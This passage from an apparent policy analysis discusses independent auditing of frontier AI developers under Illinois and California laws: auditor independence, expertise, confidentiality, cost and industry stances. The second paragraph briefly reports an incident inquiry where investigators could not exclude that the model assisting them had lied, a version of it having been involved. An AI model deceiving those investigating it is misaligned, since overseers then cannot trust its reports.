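Illinois's ban on financial interests removes the most obvious conflicts, but the developer still chooses and pays its auditor and can switch to another the following year. There are few large frontier developers, so an auditing firm with three of them as clients would lose a third of that income by upsetting one. The state could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors itself. It already charges large developers for the cost of administering the act and could collect the auditors' fees the same way.

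Assessors can also depend on a developer for their tools. The Next Web (2026) describes an investigation of an AI incident in which one company supplied the tool, paid for the inquiry and was its subject. The investigators could not rule out that the model they used had lied to them, because a version of it had been involved in the incident. The European Union avoids some of these problems with a panel of 60 independent experts, set up in June 2026. The panel's alerts can activate the European Commission's powers to investigate a model. Its members do not depend on developers for business, but they work outside the developers' offices.

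Strict independence is difficult because few people have the necessary expertise. Of the contributors to the Carnegie report, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic and Dean Ball has joined OpenAI, while Conrad Stosz works at Transluce, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. A rule that excluded anyone with recent ties to a developer could leave audits to people who know accounting but not AI. California's draft proposed waiting until 2030, which would have given the profession time to grow, but firms have little reason to train auditors before anyone has to hire them. Illinois's 2028 date gives firms a reason to start training auditors and some time to do it.

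Confidentiality is a stronger objection to publishing an audit than to conducting one. Reviewers can examine a developer's security plans without publishing them, but readers then have to trust the reviewers' judgement. A short public conclusion with a confidential annex for officials would limit that problem, provided the officials can read the annex without the developer's redactions.

Cost is a weaker objection for companies of this size, since even a $5 million audit would amount to only 1% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. Their safety researchers' time may be scarcer than money, and the researchers would have to spend some of it answering auditors' questions instead of testing models.

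Industry positions vary. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the July 2025 version of SB 53, and a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless the legislature amended it. OpenAI now says it would prefer a federal requirement for independent technical assessments and calls California's new auditing laws a step in the right direction. Anthropic's draft federal bill also gives independent evaluators a role. A single federal system would spare companies from separate state audits, but it could be weaker. Illinois accepts a federal substitute only if it requires audits at least as rigorous as the state's own.

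Ziosi and colleagues think California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment, but they defend its approach of letting companies design their own practices while the government gathers evidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation considers that approach inadequate for a federal law. It wants outside audits together with minimum standards, because an audit can only confirm that a company kept its promises, however weak. The disagreement is partly about whether anyone yet knows enough to write those standards. The framework scores suggest that a legislature could at least start writing them, since some company has already made each commitment counted toward the 54% ceiling.
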